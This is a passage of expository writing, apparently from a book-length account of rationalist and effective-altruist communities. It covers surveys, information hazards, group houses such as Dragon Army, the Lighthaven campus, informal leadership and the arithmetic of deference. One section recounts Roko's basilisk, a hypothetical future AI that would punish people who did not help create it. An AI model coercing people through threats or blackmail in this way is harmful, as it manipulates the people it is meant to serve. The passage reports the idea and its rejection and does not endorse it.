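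In the 2024 census, 7 of 19 people who had attended CFAR classes said they were very comfortable with "goal factoring", which means listing the aims an activity serves and looking for better ways to meet each one. 19 of the 169 who had not attended said the same. Screwtape thought such answers measured "a vibe", and doubted the whole set of answers because more people claimed to be very comfortable speaking truth against social pressure (36 per cent) than with calibration (21 per cent).

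Some members forecast very well. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 419* reports that Peter Wildeford, a leader of two EA organisations, came first of 2,975 entrants in the blog's annual forecasting contest after regularly finishing in about the top twenty. Luck is unlikely to explain such repeated success. But this is evidence about one person, and comparing the community with outsiders would require entrants who don't read the blog.

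### Information hazards and Roko's basilisk

Rationalists normally deal with bad ideas by discussing them, but discussion may do harm when the idea is an information hazard. Nick Bostrom introduced this term for the risk that spreading true information, such as the recipe for a dangerous virus, will hurt people or help someone to hurt them. Keeping such information secret prevents outsiders from checking the reasoning behind it, so they can't tell whether a secret is dangerous, mistaken or just convenient to keep. In 2018 MIRI decided to keep most of its new research private by default, and so gave up most outside criticism of it.

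The best-known case concerned an idea that few people believed. In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko posted an argument about the kind of benevolent AI that Yudkowsky hoped to build, one that would do what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly. Such an AI would save many lives, so building it sooner would have been better. Roko suggested that it might therefore punish people who had foreseen it and had not done all they could to help, because fear of punishment would have made them help. Most reasoners would see no point in this, since punishment could no longer change the past. The argument requires an AI that carries out threats because people predicted that it would. LessWrong users were working on decision theories with related features, since agents that can predict each other might cooperate without communicating.

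Roko presented the argument as a reason not to build such an AI, and wanted a design that could not threaten people trying to reduce existential risk. Many later accounts wrongly described it as a threat intended to raise money for AI research. Most commenters rejected the argument at once, though Roko reported that one person at the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, had terrible nightmares about it. In a reply reproduced in IFLScience's *Roko's Basilisk*, Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot and insisted, in capital letters, that a superintelligence has a motive to carry out blackmail only if people think about the blackmail in detail. He then deleted the post and banned the topic for several years. Roko later regretted writing the post.

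The community wiki's entry on *Roko's Basilisk* describes LessWrong's ban on discussing the idea as part of a general policy against spreading potential information hazards, and says the ban had the opposite effect. Other websites took up the story because of the ban. In July 2014 Slate called the basilisk the most terrifying thought experiment of all time. Members who thought the argument was silly couldn't say so on the forum, so outsiders concluded that they believed it.

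In a Reddit comment that *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* dates to 4 August 2014, Yudkowsky wrote that he had yelled "very foolishly". He was shocked that someone who thought they had found an idea that would get its hearers tortured had promptly published it. He said he had not meant that Roko was right, and that he should have explained this at length. In his view, decent people don't spread potential information hazards, whether or not a particular one turns out to be real.

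This account fits the 2010 reply better than critics allow, because the reply attacked Roko for thinking through the blackmail and never endorsed his conclusion. But it does not fully explain why the ban lasted for years, since if the argument was plainly wrong, an open rebuttal would have reassured anyone it frightened. One defence of the ban is that somebody might have repaired the argument, or that inexperienced readers might have dwelt on it before they understood the rebuttal. According to the wiki, the threat would require a great deal of shared information and trust between the AI and its victim, and neither appears to exist.

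Readers who discussed the ban after it ended thought a quiet deletion would have attracted less attention. On many forums, moderators remove comments without telling their authors, and few people notice. But members can't object to a deletion they don't know about, so deleting quietly would also have made it harder to hold the moderators to account.

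## Living together: group houses, relationships and shared venues

Most rationalists do not live with other rationalists. In the 2023 LessWrong census, 34.9 per cent of respondents lived with a partner, 26.7 per cent alone, 18.4 per cent with parents or siblings and 17.5 per cent with roommates. The census did not record whether the roommates were rationalists, and a couple in a shared house may have ticked "partner", so the share who live in rationalist group houses is uncertain.

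In the census, 56.2 per cent of respondents preferred monogamy and 16.8 per cent preferred polyamory, which means having several romantic relationships at once with everyone's knowledge. The other 25.8 per cent were uncertain or had no preference. Only 41 of 543 people (7.6 per cent) had more than one partner at the time, and 46.1 per cent had none. These figures give little support to the more lurid popular picture. *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California* (Gyges, 2026), for example, treats the whole field of AI safety as a smokescreen for a small sex cult. In 2021 the psychologist Amy Moors and colleagues reported that about one in six single American adults wanted to try polyamory. Wanting to try it is weaker than preferring it, so rationalists are probably keener than average, but the gap is not enormous.

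About 16 per cent of census respondents had dated someone they met through the LessWrong community, which is a lot for a website but unremarkable for a church or a university. A third of them were still with that person.

These averages could hide a very different Bay Area. Half of the respondents lived outside the United States, and only the 12.2 per cent already mentioned saw other members in person "all the time". Suppose that half of this core group preferred polyamory. The share among everybody else would then be

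(16.8 − 0.122 × 50) / 0.878 ≈ 12.2 per cent

The census average could be the same even if half the rationalists in the core were polyamorous, and a journalist who met only the core could accurately report that rate. The rate is probably higher in the core than among other rationalists, because people who move across a continent to be near others like them are more committed than people who read the forum at home, and they then find their friends, jobs and partners in the same few streets. Anyone with the raw census answers could check part of this by comparing the two groups.

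### Inside a group house

Residents describe the usual Bay Area house as three to five rationalists in their twenties or early thirties. Each has a bedroom, or shares one with a partner, and everyone shares the kitchen and living room. Some houses are larger and have names, such as Event Horizon, which took up two floors of a big building. In 2017 a room within five miles of downtown Berkeley cost about 1,100 dollars a month before utilities. One organiser told prospective housemates to budget up to 1,400 dollars a month for a private room, 700 each for two to a room and 350 each for four.

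*Better Living Through Group Chemistry* (Ruiz and You, 2024) gives the fullest description of how group houses run day to day, though it covers San Francisco houses in general. Based on interviews with more than a dozen residents and leaders, it describes houses with chore quotas, points and leaderboards, meetings with minutes, and house rules published on a site for sharing software. A newcomer may sublet for up to a few months before the residents vote on whether to offer a permanent place. Few of the people interviewed were known rationalists, so the details may not apply to rationalist houses.

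One couple on LessWrong bought a six-bedroom house, lived in two of the bedrooms and rented the other four to friends. The friends did not know how long they would stay, so none of them would have bought a share. The couple chose a building already divided into two flats so they could rent one out if they tired of housemates.

Some rationalists find group houses strange. When a 2017 LessWrong post opened by saying that rationalists like to live in group houses, several readers asked what the author was talking about. One, who lived in the Bay Area and knew many rationalists there, could think of only two who lived in shared homes. That reader also thought that choosing housemates from a single community was a warning sign. Another Bay Area reader was surprised that anyone had missed the houses. Both were describing their own friends, and nobody has counted how many group houses there are.

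### Rent or shared purpose?

The simplest explanation for the houses is money. Ruiz and You point to the region's very high rents and its stock of old Victorian mansions, which have many bedrooms and large common rooms. People there share homes for many reasons. Start-up founders live together to save time, and the residents of one house Ruiz and You visited raise foster children. Supernuclear's *Case Study* describes the Dhamma Pad, a rented six-bedroom house in Berkeley where six to nine adults lived between 2012 and 2018 to meditate together. They made decisions by majority vote and held gatherings of 50 to 100 people. Rationalists rented in the same market and formed houses around their own interests.

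Rent explains why people in their twenties share homes in Berkeley, but not whom they choose to live with or why they moved to one of the most expensive places in the country. They came largely because MIRI and CFAR were there, and later because their friends were.

In 2018 Greg Colbourn, an effective altruist, bought a hotel in Blackpool, a seaside resort in north-west England, and offered free room and board to people who wanted to study or work on EA projects without a salary. The EA Hotel later became a charity, the Centre for Enabling EA Learning and Research. High rents cannot explain why its guests lived together, because Blackpool has some of the cheapest property in the country and they could have rented flats there for little. Money still mattered, since free board is a strong attraction and low property prices allowed one donor to house a whole group. But almost nobody moves to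 Blackpool to be near a technology company, and the guests had little reason to live in the same building except their shared aims.

### Dragon Army

In 2017 Duncan Sabien, a CFAR instructor, proposed a much stricter kind of group house. He counted twenty or thirty existing houses and thought they were pleasant but produced few projects and left many residents lonely. He also thought people give up on improving themselves because a new habit, such as piano practice, feels worse before it feels better, and most quit during this "unpleasant valley". Residents of his house would promise to stay for six months, so they would have to get through that period.

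Sabien named the house Dragon Army, after the hero's squad of trainee soldiers in the science-fiction novel *Ender's Game*. He would be the commander and Eli Tyre the first officer. The draft charter committed each member to about 90 hours a month, 15 of them under the commander's sole direction. In the first eight weeks, members would exercise together three times a week, eat and review the week together, meet in small groups, and meet the commander one-on-one twice a week. The plan set aside only 100 minutes of roughly 16 hours a week for projects that anyone outside the house might see. One sympathetic reader thought the plan was most likely to fail here, because people improve a skill fastest when they need it to finish something else.

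The members would also try at least one new house rule a week. Each rule needed more than 60 per cent in favour, less than 20 per cent against and no veto. Early candidates included a house salute and a "culture of abundance", under which anyone could eat whatever was in the fridge. Readers predicted that nobody would buy milk. The "anti-Singer rule" was aimed at the problem of bystanders who each wait for someone else to act. When a housemate called for help, the nearest person had to help or say no aloud, which passed the duty to the next nearest.

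Anyone who left early would keep paying their share of the rent until they found an acceptable replacement, or until the house had turned down three plausible candidates. Readers pressed Sabien to make leaving easier, and he offered concessions.

Readers on LessWrong mostly offered constructive criticism, while many on the blogging site Tumblr were horrified. Scott Alexander at first took the LessWrong response as a good sign, but later called the house a very bad idea. The sympathetic reader published odds of 20 per cent for success, 30 for a failure that taught people something, 25 for a slow fade into an ordinary house and 25 for a disaster, mostly of the usual housemate kind.

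The house ran for six months from the autumn of 2017, with Sabien and ten others. For about the first six weeks they all got up and exercised together three times a week, missing it only when ill or away. They then declared this a success and moved on. The early starts did not suit some people, and the exercise was not helping about half of them with their own fitness goals. Sabien started a system of three-week experiments, which lapsed after the third. Formal weekly check-ins did not begin until several months in. Late in the six months, a member asked whether the house actually had standards, and Sabien answered, "No, and it's my fault."

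In *Dragon Army Retrospective* (2018), Sabien graded the house B− against an ordinary rationalist house and D− against its charter. He gave himself a D and the other members an average of C+. A resident who commented on the retrospective broadly agreed, saying that the house had failed at its stated goals but was 10 to 30 per cent better than it would have been if the same people had simply moved in together. Both were judging their own home and had no second house to compare it with, although Sabien's low grade for himself makes it less likely that he was defending the project.

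Sabien thought he should have explained the house to its members as a stag hunt, a standard puzzle about cooperation. In his version, ten people can each help to hunt a stag or chase a rabbit alone, and the group shares everything it catches. Hunting the stag takes 5 units of effort per person, and a stag is worth 100. Chasing a rabbit takes 1 unit, and a rabbit is worth 3. The stag escapes if even one hunter leaves. Each person gains 5 if all ten hunt the stag and 2 if all ten chase rabbits. If one person leaves for a rabbit, the other nine have each used 5 units of effort for a share of that rabbit.

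The numbers imply how reliable the hunters must be. A hunter who leaves saves 4 units of effort and receives 0.3 as a share of the rabbit, so staying costs 4.3. Staying earns 10 if all nine others stay too. If each of them stays with probability *p*, independently of the rest, staying is worthwhile when

10 × p⁹ > 4.3

which means that *p* must exceed about 0.91. If everyone is 95 per cent reliable, the group catches the stag 63 per cent of the time and the hunt is worth joining. At 90 per cent it succeeds only 39 per cent of the time, and a sensible person goes after rabbits. Small lapses can therefore unravel a cooperative household, as Sabien feared, but his figures do not support the charter's call for reliability of "something like 99.99%".

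Most housework does not resemble a stag hunt. A commenter pointed out that a person who cleans the bathroom sink alone still leaves it cleaner for everyone. Another replied that a house event is a better example, because someone who cancels other plans to be there on time gets little if half the house is late.

Sabien also described four roles that members drifted into. The White Knight assumes everyone has agreed to an all-out effort, makes one, and then feels betrayed. The Red Knight avoids commitments for fear of being judged. The Black Knight, often a burned-out White Knight, keeps every promise but does nothing more. The Ghost is at work, away or behind a closed door. He thought he should have steered some members out before the house began and given the rest more orders.

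A commenter argued that Sabien had little authority over the residents of Dragon Army. A drill sergeant can expel a recruit with little consequence for himself, while the recruit loses a career. Sabien's recruits paid rent, and some had signed the lease, so he could expel them from Dragon Army but not from the house. His orders were in effect proposals that residents could negotiate as equals. Push-ups and five-dollar fines worked as long as everyone enjoyed playing along. A resident confirmed most of this, but added that everyone would have deferred to Sabien if it had come to an expulsion. The commenter thought a commander would need to house people for free to have real power over them. The EA Hotel did house people for free, though its owner did not set out to command them.

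Sabien took the absence of any disaster as proof that the loudest critics had been wrong. Six quiet months do refute those who thought abuse was certain, but they are weak evidence against less extreme predictions. A quiet six months would have a 50 per cent chance if the risk of serious harm was 50 per cent, and a 95 per cent chance if the risk was 5 per cent, so it favours the lower estimate by less than two to one. One critic visited, found residents who seemed able to stand up to strong personalities, and stopped thinking the place dangerous.

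Matt Goldenberg and Conor White-Sullivan, who had watched the Dragon Army experiment closely, later planned a Bay Area house called *Symbiosis* for four to seven people, at 800 to 1,100 dollars a room. They dropped the commander and the assumption that members would arrive fully committed, but kept push-ups as a penalty for lateness, at five per minute up to 50. Anyone who skipped a house event would pay 30 dollars. Unlike Dragon Army, the plan had a clear exit rule: the house would ask members to leave if their attendance was below 80 per cent at two quarterly reviews in a row.

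### Kanter's six mechanisms

Americans had tried stricter forms of communal living long before. In *Commitment and Community* (1972), the sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter compared thirty communes founded in the United States between 1780 and 1860. She counted the nine that lasted at least 25 years as successes. These had done more than the others to bind their members, and she sorted their methods into six mechanisms. Sacrifice and investment give members more to lose by leaving. Renunciation and communion attach members to one another. Mortification and transcendence lead members to accept the group's authority as right.

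The table scores the houses on each mechanism, from 0 (absent) to 2 (strong). The scores are rough judgements, and Kanter's measures were more detailed.

| Mechanism | What the old communes did | Ordinary group house | Dragon Army's charter | Dragon Army in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sacrifice | Gave up alcohol, sex or comfort | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Investment | Signed over property and labour for good | 1 | 1 | 1 |
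| Renunciation | Loosened ties to outsiders, family and spouse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Communion | Worked, ate and worshipped together | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Mortification | Confessed faults and accepted public criticism | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Transcendence | Followed an inspired leader and a sacred purpose | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Total out of 12 | | 2 | 8 | 5 |

An ordinary house gets a point for investment because a tenant who leaves may lose money, and one for communion because the housemates chose one another and often eat together. Dragon Army's charter called for chants, salutes and a commander whom members would trust over their own judgement. But Sabien gave few orders and introduced few rituals, and he came to think it was a mistake to do so little of either. The resident doubted that chants and hand signals would have changed much, since about three clearly important things had also gone undone.

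These houses differ most from the old communes in renunciation, the giving up of ties that compete with the group. Sabien worried that his members were too loosely tied to the house, and in its last two months many drifted back to earlier friends. Rationalist polyamory also differs from the group marriage at Oneida, a commune in New York State that Kanter counted among her successes. Oneida's leaders managed who slept with whom so that no couple would grow too attached, whereas rationalists who practise polyamory choose their own partners.

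Kanter measured how long communes lasted, so a low score isn't a fault in a house that people expect to leave at thirty, and nobody meant Dragon Army to last 25 years. Her comparison also doesn't show whether rituals made communes last, because a commune that survives for decades has time to collect them. Most of her nine successes were religious, which may have helped them in other ways. The mechanisms also keep a group together whether or not it is good for its members. Leverage Research, whose staff lived and worked together, went much further along this scale than any of these houses.

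### Neighbours and children

In 2017 a LessWrong user called Alicorn proposed a "Baugruppe", the German word for a group of people who jointly plan and own a building in which each household has its own flat. Alicorn lived in a four-bedroom house and liked having housemates and guests, but three children would fill every room. Housemates were valuable partly as "alloparents", adults other than the parents who help to look after a child. They let a parent eat a meal or use the bathroom in peace, which a friend ten minutes' drive away can't do. Many people would enjoy living near a small child but don't want one in their kitchen, so separate flats in the same building would suit both them and the parents. Alicorn thought there was demand for at least two buildings of ten to twenty adults, one in the East Bay and one in the South Bay, and hoped that a millionaire might offer to help.

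Readers who had tried something similar warned that people who promise to join often drop out when the deposit is due. One parent had lived in a close community where most members said they would stay, but only some did once the children arrived. Because eight flats need eight buyers at once, one reader suggested that three settled couples buy the building and rent out the other flats, though this would concentrate the risk on a few households. Another concern was child abuse in shared homes. The reader who raised it cited alarming figures that another reader could not trace to a sound source. The concern remains without those figures, since parents in such a building would be trusting many adults they had not known for long.

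The law was the hardest obstacle. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 bars sellers and landlords from rejecting people because of their race, religion, sex or family status, among other grounds. A veteran of shared housing told Alicorn that any attempt to reserve flats for rationalists would be illegal. That was slightly overstated, since the Act does not mention rationalists. But it does protect religion, and only a few per cent of the community are committed theists, so a seller who picked buyers for their beliefs would risk a lawsuit. Rationalists could still choose their housemates, because in 2012 the federal appeals court that covers California ruled that the Act does not apply to a person's choice of roommate.

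American cohousing groups, which build private homes around shared spaces, rely on voluntary sorting. They advertise what they are, hope the right people buy, and tolerate residents who never come to group dinners. In some, investors have bought units and let them to anyone. The proposal does not appear to have led to a rationalist Baugruppe. People instead adopted an informal version, in which friends rent or buy separate homes on one street. This requires no legal work or wealthy backer, but nobody controls who moves in when a friend leaves.

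Demand for shared family housing depends on children, most of whom have not been born. In the 2023 census, 85 per cent of respondents had no children, and 34.5 per cent planned to have some or to have more. Ruiz and You found group-house veterans in San Francisco at the same stage. Several had lost interest in big houses as they neared thirty and wanted private homes with shared gardens. Treehouse, the home for foster families, had six adults and three children, and the adults spent a lot of time resolving disagreements about how to raise the children.

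### Lighthaven

Lighthaven, formerly a hotel called the Rose Garden Inn, is a campus of about 30,000 square feet in downtown Berkeley run by Lightcone Infrastructure. Lightcone's *The Lightcone is nothing without its people* lists conferences, research scholars and training programmes among what the organisation hosts there. A filing in the FTX bankruptcy describes talks throughout 2022 between FTX's foundation and CFAR, of which Lightcone was then a part, about buying the property as a retreat centre for effective altruists. Lightcone completed the purchase on about 4 November 2022, a week before FTX filed for bankruptcy. A company belonging to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, lent 20 million dollars for the purchase and renovation, and it can take the property if Lightcone fails to repay.

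Renovation and a neighbouring property together cost between 7 and 8 million dollars. Part of this came from the Tallinn loan and most of the rest from two funders of work on existential risk, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support* records two earlier grants totalling 4.5 million dollars over two years, for LessWrong and for offices that Lightcone ran. The next round, described in Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023), was smaller, with 2.59 million dollars for LessWrong and new projects and a final "exit grant" of 370,000 dollars for everything else.

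Lightcone Infrastructure then had to find customers. Its announcement, *The Lighthaven Campus is open for bookings*, advertised seven renovated buildings at roughly 100 to 250 dollars per person per day, with lower prices for projects that the staff thought were good for the world. Anyone else could book too, which brought in money and some criticism. One critic urged effective altruists not to donate, partly because the campus had hosted an event at which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, spoke.

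For 2026, Lightcone Infrastructure budgeted 1.6 million dollars for the campus's upkeep and 1 million for its mortgage. Property tax alone came to 300,000 dollars. Lightcone expected 2.55 million in income across all its work, so the campus would roughly cover its own costs if nearly all of that came from bookings. LessWrong and core staff salaries would still need donations, and Lightcone asked supporters for about 2 million dollars. By June 2026 its donation page, *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, showed 1,457,155 dollars. According to the same page, the campus had recently received about 500,000 dollars a year in support, which paid for more than 35 programmes and large events with many thousands of visitors.

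*Public hands* (Thornton 2026) describes an evening at Lighthaven that September for people afraid that AI would kill them. There were artificial turf, gas heaters and good gluten-free pizza, and a moderator told the crowd of about seventy that it numbered five hundred. Posters advertised a march from OpenAI's headquarters to Anthropic's and on to City Hall to demand a pause in AI development. When the moderator asked sceptics to raise their hands, Thornton and a friend did so and were led to a separate room. Thornton disliked nearly everyone there and repeated the rumour of orgies without evidence, so the piece is a poor guide to what rationalists are like at home, but the Lighthaven event it describes sounds much like any other conference.

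### Should the community and its projects be separate?

A place that hosts parties, research fellows and political campaigns mixes social life with work, which Sarah Constantin thought people should keep apart. In *The Craft is Not The Community* (2017) Constantin, who then lived on a street in Berkeley with friends as neighbours, argued that the Berkeley group's real core value was "unconditional tolerance of weirdos". Constantin approved of this and wanted to raise children there. The group had set up shared houses, made a serious plan for a Baugruppe and begun to provide mutual aid.

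The argument is that a project aimed at results in the outside world has to reject incompetent people and expect good work from the rest. A community exists for the particular people in it and cannot replace them, least of all their children, with more capable people. A group that tries to be both will either hurt its members or lower its standards. Constantin, who was working on drug development at a firm with no rationalist connection, noted that rationalists who had built successful companies had hired the best people they could find, in or out of the community. Artificial intelligence research likewise needs the strongest scientists available, regardless of their social ties.

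Constantin suggested judging doubtful cases by whether a group produces something outsiders can use, such as a product or a published result. By this test, a group that changes only its members' feelings counts as a community activity, even if it is legally a charity and its founders talk about saving the world.

Dragon Army fits this well. Sabien gave the house a B− as a home and a D− as an ambitious project, which comes close to separating the two halves. But the case is weaker evidence than it looks, because the commander's lack of power and the scattered schedule would have made the projects fail anyway.

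Constantin first claimed that rationalists scored no better than other educated people on tests of bias, then corrected this in the essay after remembering that respondents to the 2012 LessWrong survey did better than the participants in the original studies. The correction was fair, though the original participants were often ordinary students, and LessWrong users may have recognised the tests.

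Others disagreed about what the community was for. Zvi Mowshowitz, who helped build the New York group, was dismayed by Constantin's description of Berkeley because a shared mission had drawn him in. In 2019 Raymond Arnold, who started the Secular Solstice, distinguished a "village", where people look after one another, from a "mission" to protect humanity's future. He thought the two were too entangled in Berkeley to separate, since the people on the mission also needed somewhere to live.

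Separation also has a practical drawback. In a small field, people who know one another can start a project in a week, while judging a stranger's competence takes much longer. About one census respondent in eight had found a job or an employee through the community. Constantin would reply that those employers searched a very small pool. Both claims can be true, and the balance depends on how many good candidates there are outside that pool. In 2017, when hardly anyone else worked on AI safety, there were few. By 2026 there were many more, which makes the case for hiring strangers much stronger than when Constantin wrote.

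## Status, deference and money

Most members of both communities know whose opinions count, although neither community assigns ranks. Employers use that knowledge when hiring, and readers use it to decide which essays to trust. Evidence of members' standing comes mainly from their accounts of one another, which people with a grievance have more reason to write.

### What earns standing

Writing is the most open route to status. Anyone can submit a post to LessWrong or the EA Forum, and popular posts raise the writer's karma. In January 2023 about ten effective altruists published *Doing EA Better*, a critique of more than 20,000 words. They stayed anonymous because they feared for their careers and grants. The critique describes how introductory courses come to assign informal posts by well-known members, often ones their writers never meant to be definitive.

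Perceived intelligence matters too. The same critics think effective altruists treat ability as a single quantity, which makes it natural to trust whoever seems to have the most. A visitor who interviewed people in Berkeley in February 2023 met a young AI safety researcher who avoided asking any question that might sound stupid. He had come to find mentors and thought people would ignore him if he seemed slow. Months later he was less sure of this account. The visitor formally interviewed fewer than ten people, talked casually with about thirty, and wrote up the experiences of around ten as short stories under invented names. The visitor chose some stories because they seemed typical and others because they were surprising, so the collection can't show how common any of these experiences is.

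In 2024, Rethink Priorities surveyed 25 attendees of the Meta Coordination Forum, an invitation-only meeting for people who run or fund the core EA organisations. The attendees said they valued good judgement, altruism and honesty most, and analytical intelligence less. Questionnaire ratings are weak evidence of whom the same people listen to in social settings.

Members also gain standing by showing commitment, through a pledge, a diet or a change of career. Effective altruists describe someone who shares their aims as "value-aligned". The anonymous critics argue that in practice this means accepting a whole package of views, including longtermism, utilitarianism, Bayesian habits of thought and a belief in steady historical progress. They say funders and employers often prefer an inexperienced applicant with these views to an outside expert without them. A small organisation can't check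 every decision its staff make, so it does better if they share its goals, but that is hardly a reason to look for a shared theory of history.

A job at an EA or AI safety organisation is probably the clearest mark of standing. On average, attendees at the 2024 forum would have given up about 2 million dollars of the movement's money to gain one person as promising as their typical junior recruit, and 7.3 million for a senior one. A few very high answers pull up these averages, and some respondents found the questions confusing, but the figures help explain the prestige of being chosen. *My mistakes on the path to impact* describes an offer of a job trial at Open Philanthropy in 2018, which its writer could not take up for visa reasons. Members thought so highly of that selection process that the writer expected to find work at another EA organisation easily, and was surprised when this did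 not happen.

### How a group without ranks gets leaders

The best-known account of informal leadership comes from the women's liberation movement, whose discussion groups often refused on principle to have leaders. Freeman (1972), in *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, argued that no group can avoid having a structure. People who meet for long enough develop habits about who speaks, who listens and who decides. If a group doesn't write down its rules, only a few members know them.

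In Freeman's account, power goes to friends who work on the same cause. They see one another between meetings, so they have often settled their opinions before a meeting starts. They interrupt one another less and repeat one another's points. Freeman called such friends an elite, meaning a small group with power over a larger one and no direct responsibility to it. They need not plot anything, and they may not want the power. The larger group can't take the power away because it never gave it to them.

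A newcomer joins the elite by befriending a respected member, who acts as a sponsor, and eventually being invited in. This takes time that people with demanding jobs elsewhere don't have. It also selects for what people look for in friends, such as a similar background and a pleasant manner, over competence.

In one of the Berkeley stories, a man ran into an established professional who took a liking to him and invited him to an after-hours office party. He had not known such parties existed. Several prominent AI alignment researchers were there, and the conversations gave him ideas for his own research. He compared the encounter to a computer game in which talking to the right character unlocks the next event, and he thought he should talk to people like her more often.

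The movement's grantmakers sometimes fund their friends. According to the anonymous critics, many of its most powerful people are or were close friends, flatmates or partners. In August 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, disclosed that several grants had gone to its grantmakers' housemates and personal friends. The fund later announced stricter rules, but the critics could find no public statements about conflicts of interest after August 2019. Grantmakers who know an applicant have better information than strangers do, but they also have a reason to favour the applicant. Outsiders can't tell whether information or favouritism decided a grant unless the fund discloses the relationship.

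Freeman also explained how leaderless movements acquire celebrities. Journalists want someone to speak for the group, and if it refuses to choose a spokesperson, they pick one themselves. The group can't dismiss that person because it never appointed them. In effective altruism, William MacAskill made most of the media appearances. Toby Ord and Sam Bankman-Fried came next, with considerably fewer.

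The Meta Coordination Forum is a good test of how far the theory applies. Ordinary members can't elect or remove the attendees, yet the organisers asked the attendees about the direction of the whole movement. On average they wanted 45.2 per cent of its resources to go to longtermist causes, 23.8 per cent to animals and 22.6 per cent to people alive today. They thought the movement should spend about 12 per cent of its money each year. Nobody has to act on these answers, but when the EA Infrastructure Fund recommended a grant for the survey, it warned that readers might defer to the results too much, which is the kind of influence Freeman had in mind.

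Other features fit less well. The organisers chose people for the 2024 meeting with an eye to branding and funding decisions, so friendship was not the stated reason for inviting them. The attendees disagreed a good deal, and their answers on the longtermist share ranged from about 25 to 80 per cent. Publishing the results also follows Freeman's advice that groups should spread information as widely as possible.

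Freeman's groups also had almost no formal organisations, while effective altruism has dozens, with boards and payrolls. A smaller part of her essay fits better, where she observed that national organisations with a formal structure ended up setting the direction for the loose local groups, whose members became "the troops". EA student and city groups have much the same relationship with the Centre for Effective Altruism and its funders. She also expected unstructured movements to produce "much motion and few results", which is plainly wrong about a movement that directs over a billion dollars a year. Money from a few donors lets people coordinate without voting.

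Cathy Levine objected in *The Tyranny of Tyranny*, published in the journal *Black Rose* in 1974, that Freeman had maligned small leaderless groups, which many women had chosen deliberately. This defence works well for groups that meet to talk, but less well for groups that hand out grants. Freeman wanted groups to delegate tasks democratically, hold the people who do them to account, rotate the work and give everyone access to shared resources. As an example of a resource that gave one member too much influence, she cited a printing press owned by that member's husband.

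### Deference and its arithmetic

Deference means adopting a belief because someone trusted holds it, without checking their reasons. Effective altruists defer to experts, insiders and funders, and each kind of deference carries different risks.

*Deference Culture in EA* (Joey, 2022) traced the movement's habit of deference to donors' trust in charity evaluators such as GiveWell. Joey reasoned that evaluating charities takes a full-time team, so a typical donor does best by trusting one, as patients trust doctors. Joey was more troubled that highly involved members also deferred on which cause to work on and which career to choose, without looking into either themselves.

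Deference to insiders looks similar, but the trusted person's authority comes partly from standing in the community. The usual example is AI timelines, which are estimates of when AI will reach or pass human ability. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (2022) suspected that few people who quoted a date had worked it out themselves, and that the community's beliefs on the subject might all come from about ten people. Clarke then asked forum users whom they trusted most. According to *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke 2023), the most common answers among the 91 respondents were their own judgement and Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Respondents named a wider range of people than Clarke had expected, but some of those people may have been deferring to others on the list, and forum users with their own view had more reason to answer.

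Cotra, the most trusted person in that survey, worked for the movement's largest donor, which also shows how hard it is to separate insiders from funders. People often defer to funders without believing they are right. An applicant who depends on a grant may say nothing. According to the anonymous critics, some members feign ignorance and ask naive questions so that they can raise an objection without stating it. In both cases, outsiders see more agreement than there is.

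Deference makes agreement weaker evidence. Suppose a yes-or-no question starts at even odds, and anyone who studies it alone gets the right answer 70 per cent of the time. One such opinion moves the odds to 7 to 3. If *n* people have studied the question separately and all agree, the odds that they are right are

(0.7 / 0.3)ⁿ

Now suppose that five people agree.

| How the five reached their view | Separate opinions | Chance that they are right |
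|---|---|---|
| Each studied the question alone | 5 | 98.6% |
| Two studied it alone and three copied them | 2 | 84.5% |
| One studied it and four copied | 1 | 70% |

An observer who takes the third case for the first will be nearly certain of something that has a 30 per cent chance of being wrong. People can fall into the same trap without copying anyone, because those who have read the same essays tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of *n* forecasters have an average correlation of *r*, their average is only as good as that of

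n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent forecasters of the same skill. A hundred people with a correlation of 0.3 are worth about 3.3 independent ones, and adding another thousand hardly changes the figure.

Defenders of deference reply that a newcomer who refuses to defer will usually be wrong more often. Suppose that a newcomer answers yes-or-no questions correctly 55 per cent of the time and a specialist 70 per cent. If 101 such newcomers each worked alone and then voted, the majority would be right about 84 per cent of the time, but if they all copied the specialist it would be right only 70 per cent of the time. Deferring would therefore make each newcomer more accurate and the group's vote less accurate. The example overstates the benefit of independence, since real newcomers read much the same material and so tend to make the same mistakes. Voting also makes a group less accurate than any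 one of its members if each is right less than half the time.

People can keep most of the benefits of both independent thinking and deference by stating two views, the one they reached alone and the one they hold after hearing everybody else. Others can then count the first as independent evidence and base their decisions on the second. *Tools for deferring gracefully* assumes that nobody can study every important question. It lists three dangers of deference: errors can spread from person to person, questions can seem settled when they aren't, and people can lose the motivation that comes from working things out.

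Another argument on the EA Forum is that the movement should use more open authority. An employee can say that a manager's plan is mistaken and still follow it. Effective altruists like people to act on their own judgement, so they are reluctant to give orders and have to get people to agree instead. Pressure to hold the right beliefs then takes the place of an ordinary chain of command. The argument seems right for organisations with salaries and managers, and it is close to Freeman's point about hidden rules, but it offers little help to the applicant who stays silent.

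So far, newcomers who deferred to insiders about AI have done better than those who trusted the general scepticism of the time. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), admitted in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that people who expected powerful AI soon had predicted events much better than he had. But a forecast shared by a thousand people counts as only one successful prediction, and it doesn't show how good their judgement is about charities or about one another.

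### Funders and the fear of offending them

By 2022 almost every large EA organisation had started or grown with Open Philanthropy's money. The FTX Future Fund, financed by Bankman-Fried's fortune, launched in February of that year and planned to give away at least 100 million dollars within months. Both supported work on existential risk, which had few other donors. Disagreeing with a funder was therefore riskier in this field than in cancer research, which many foundations support.

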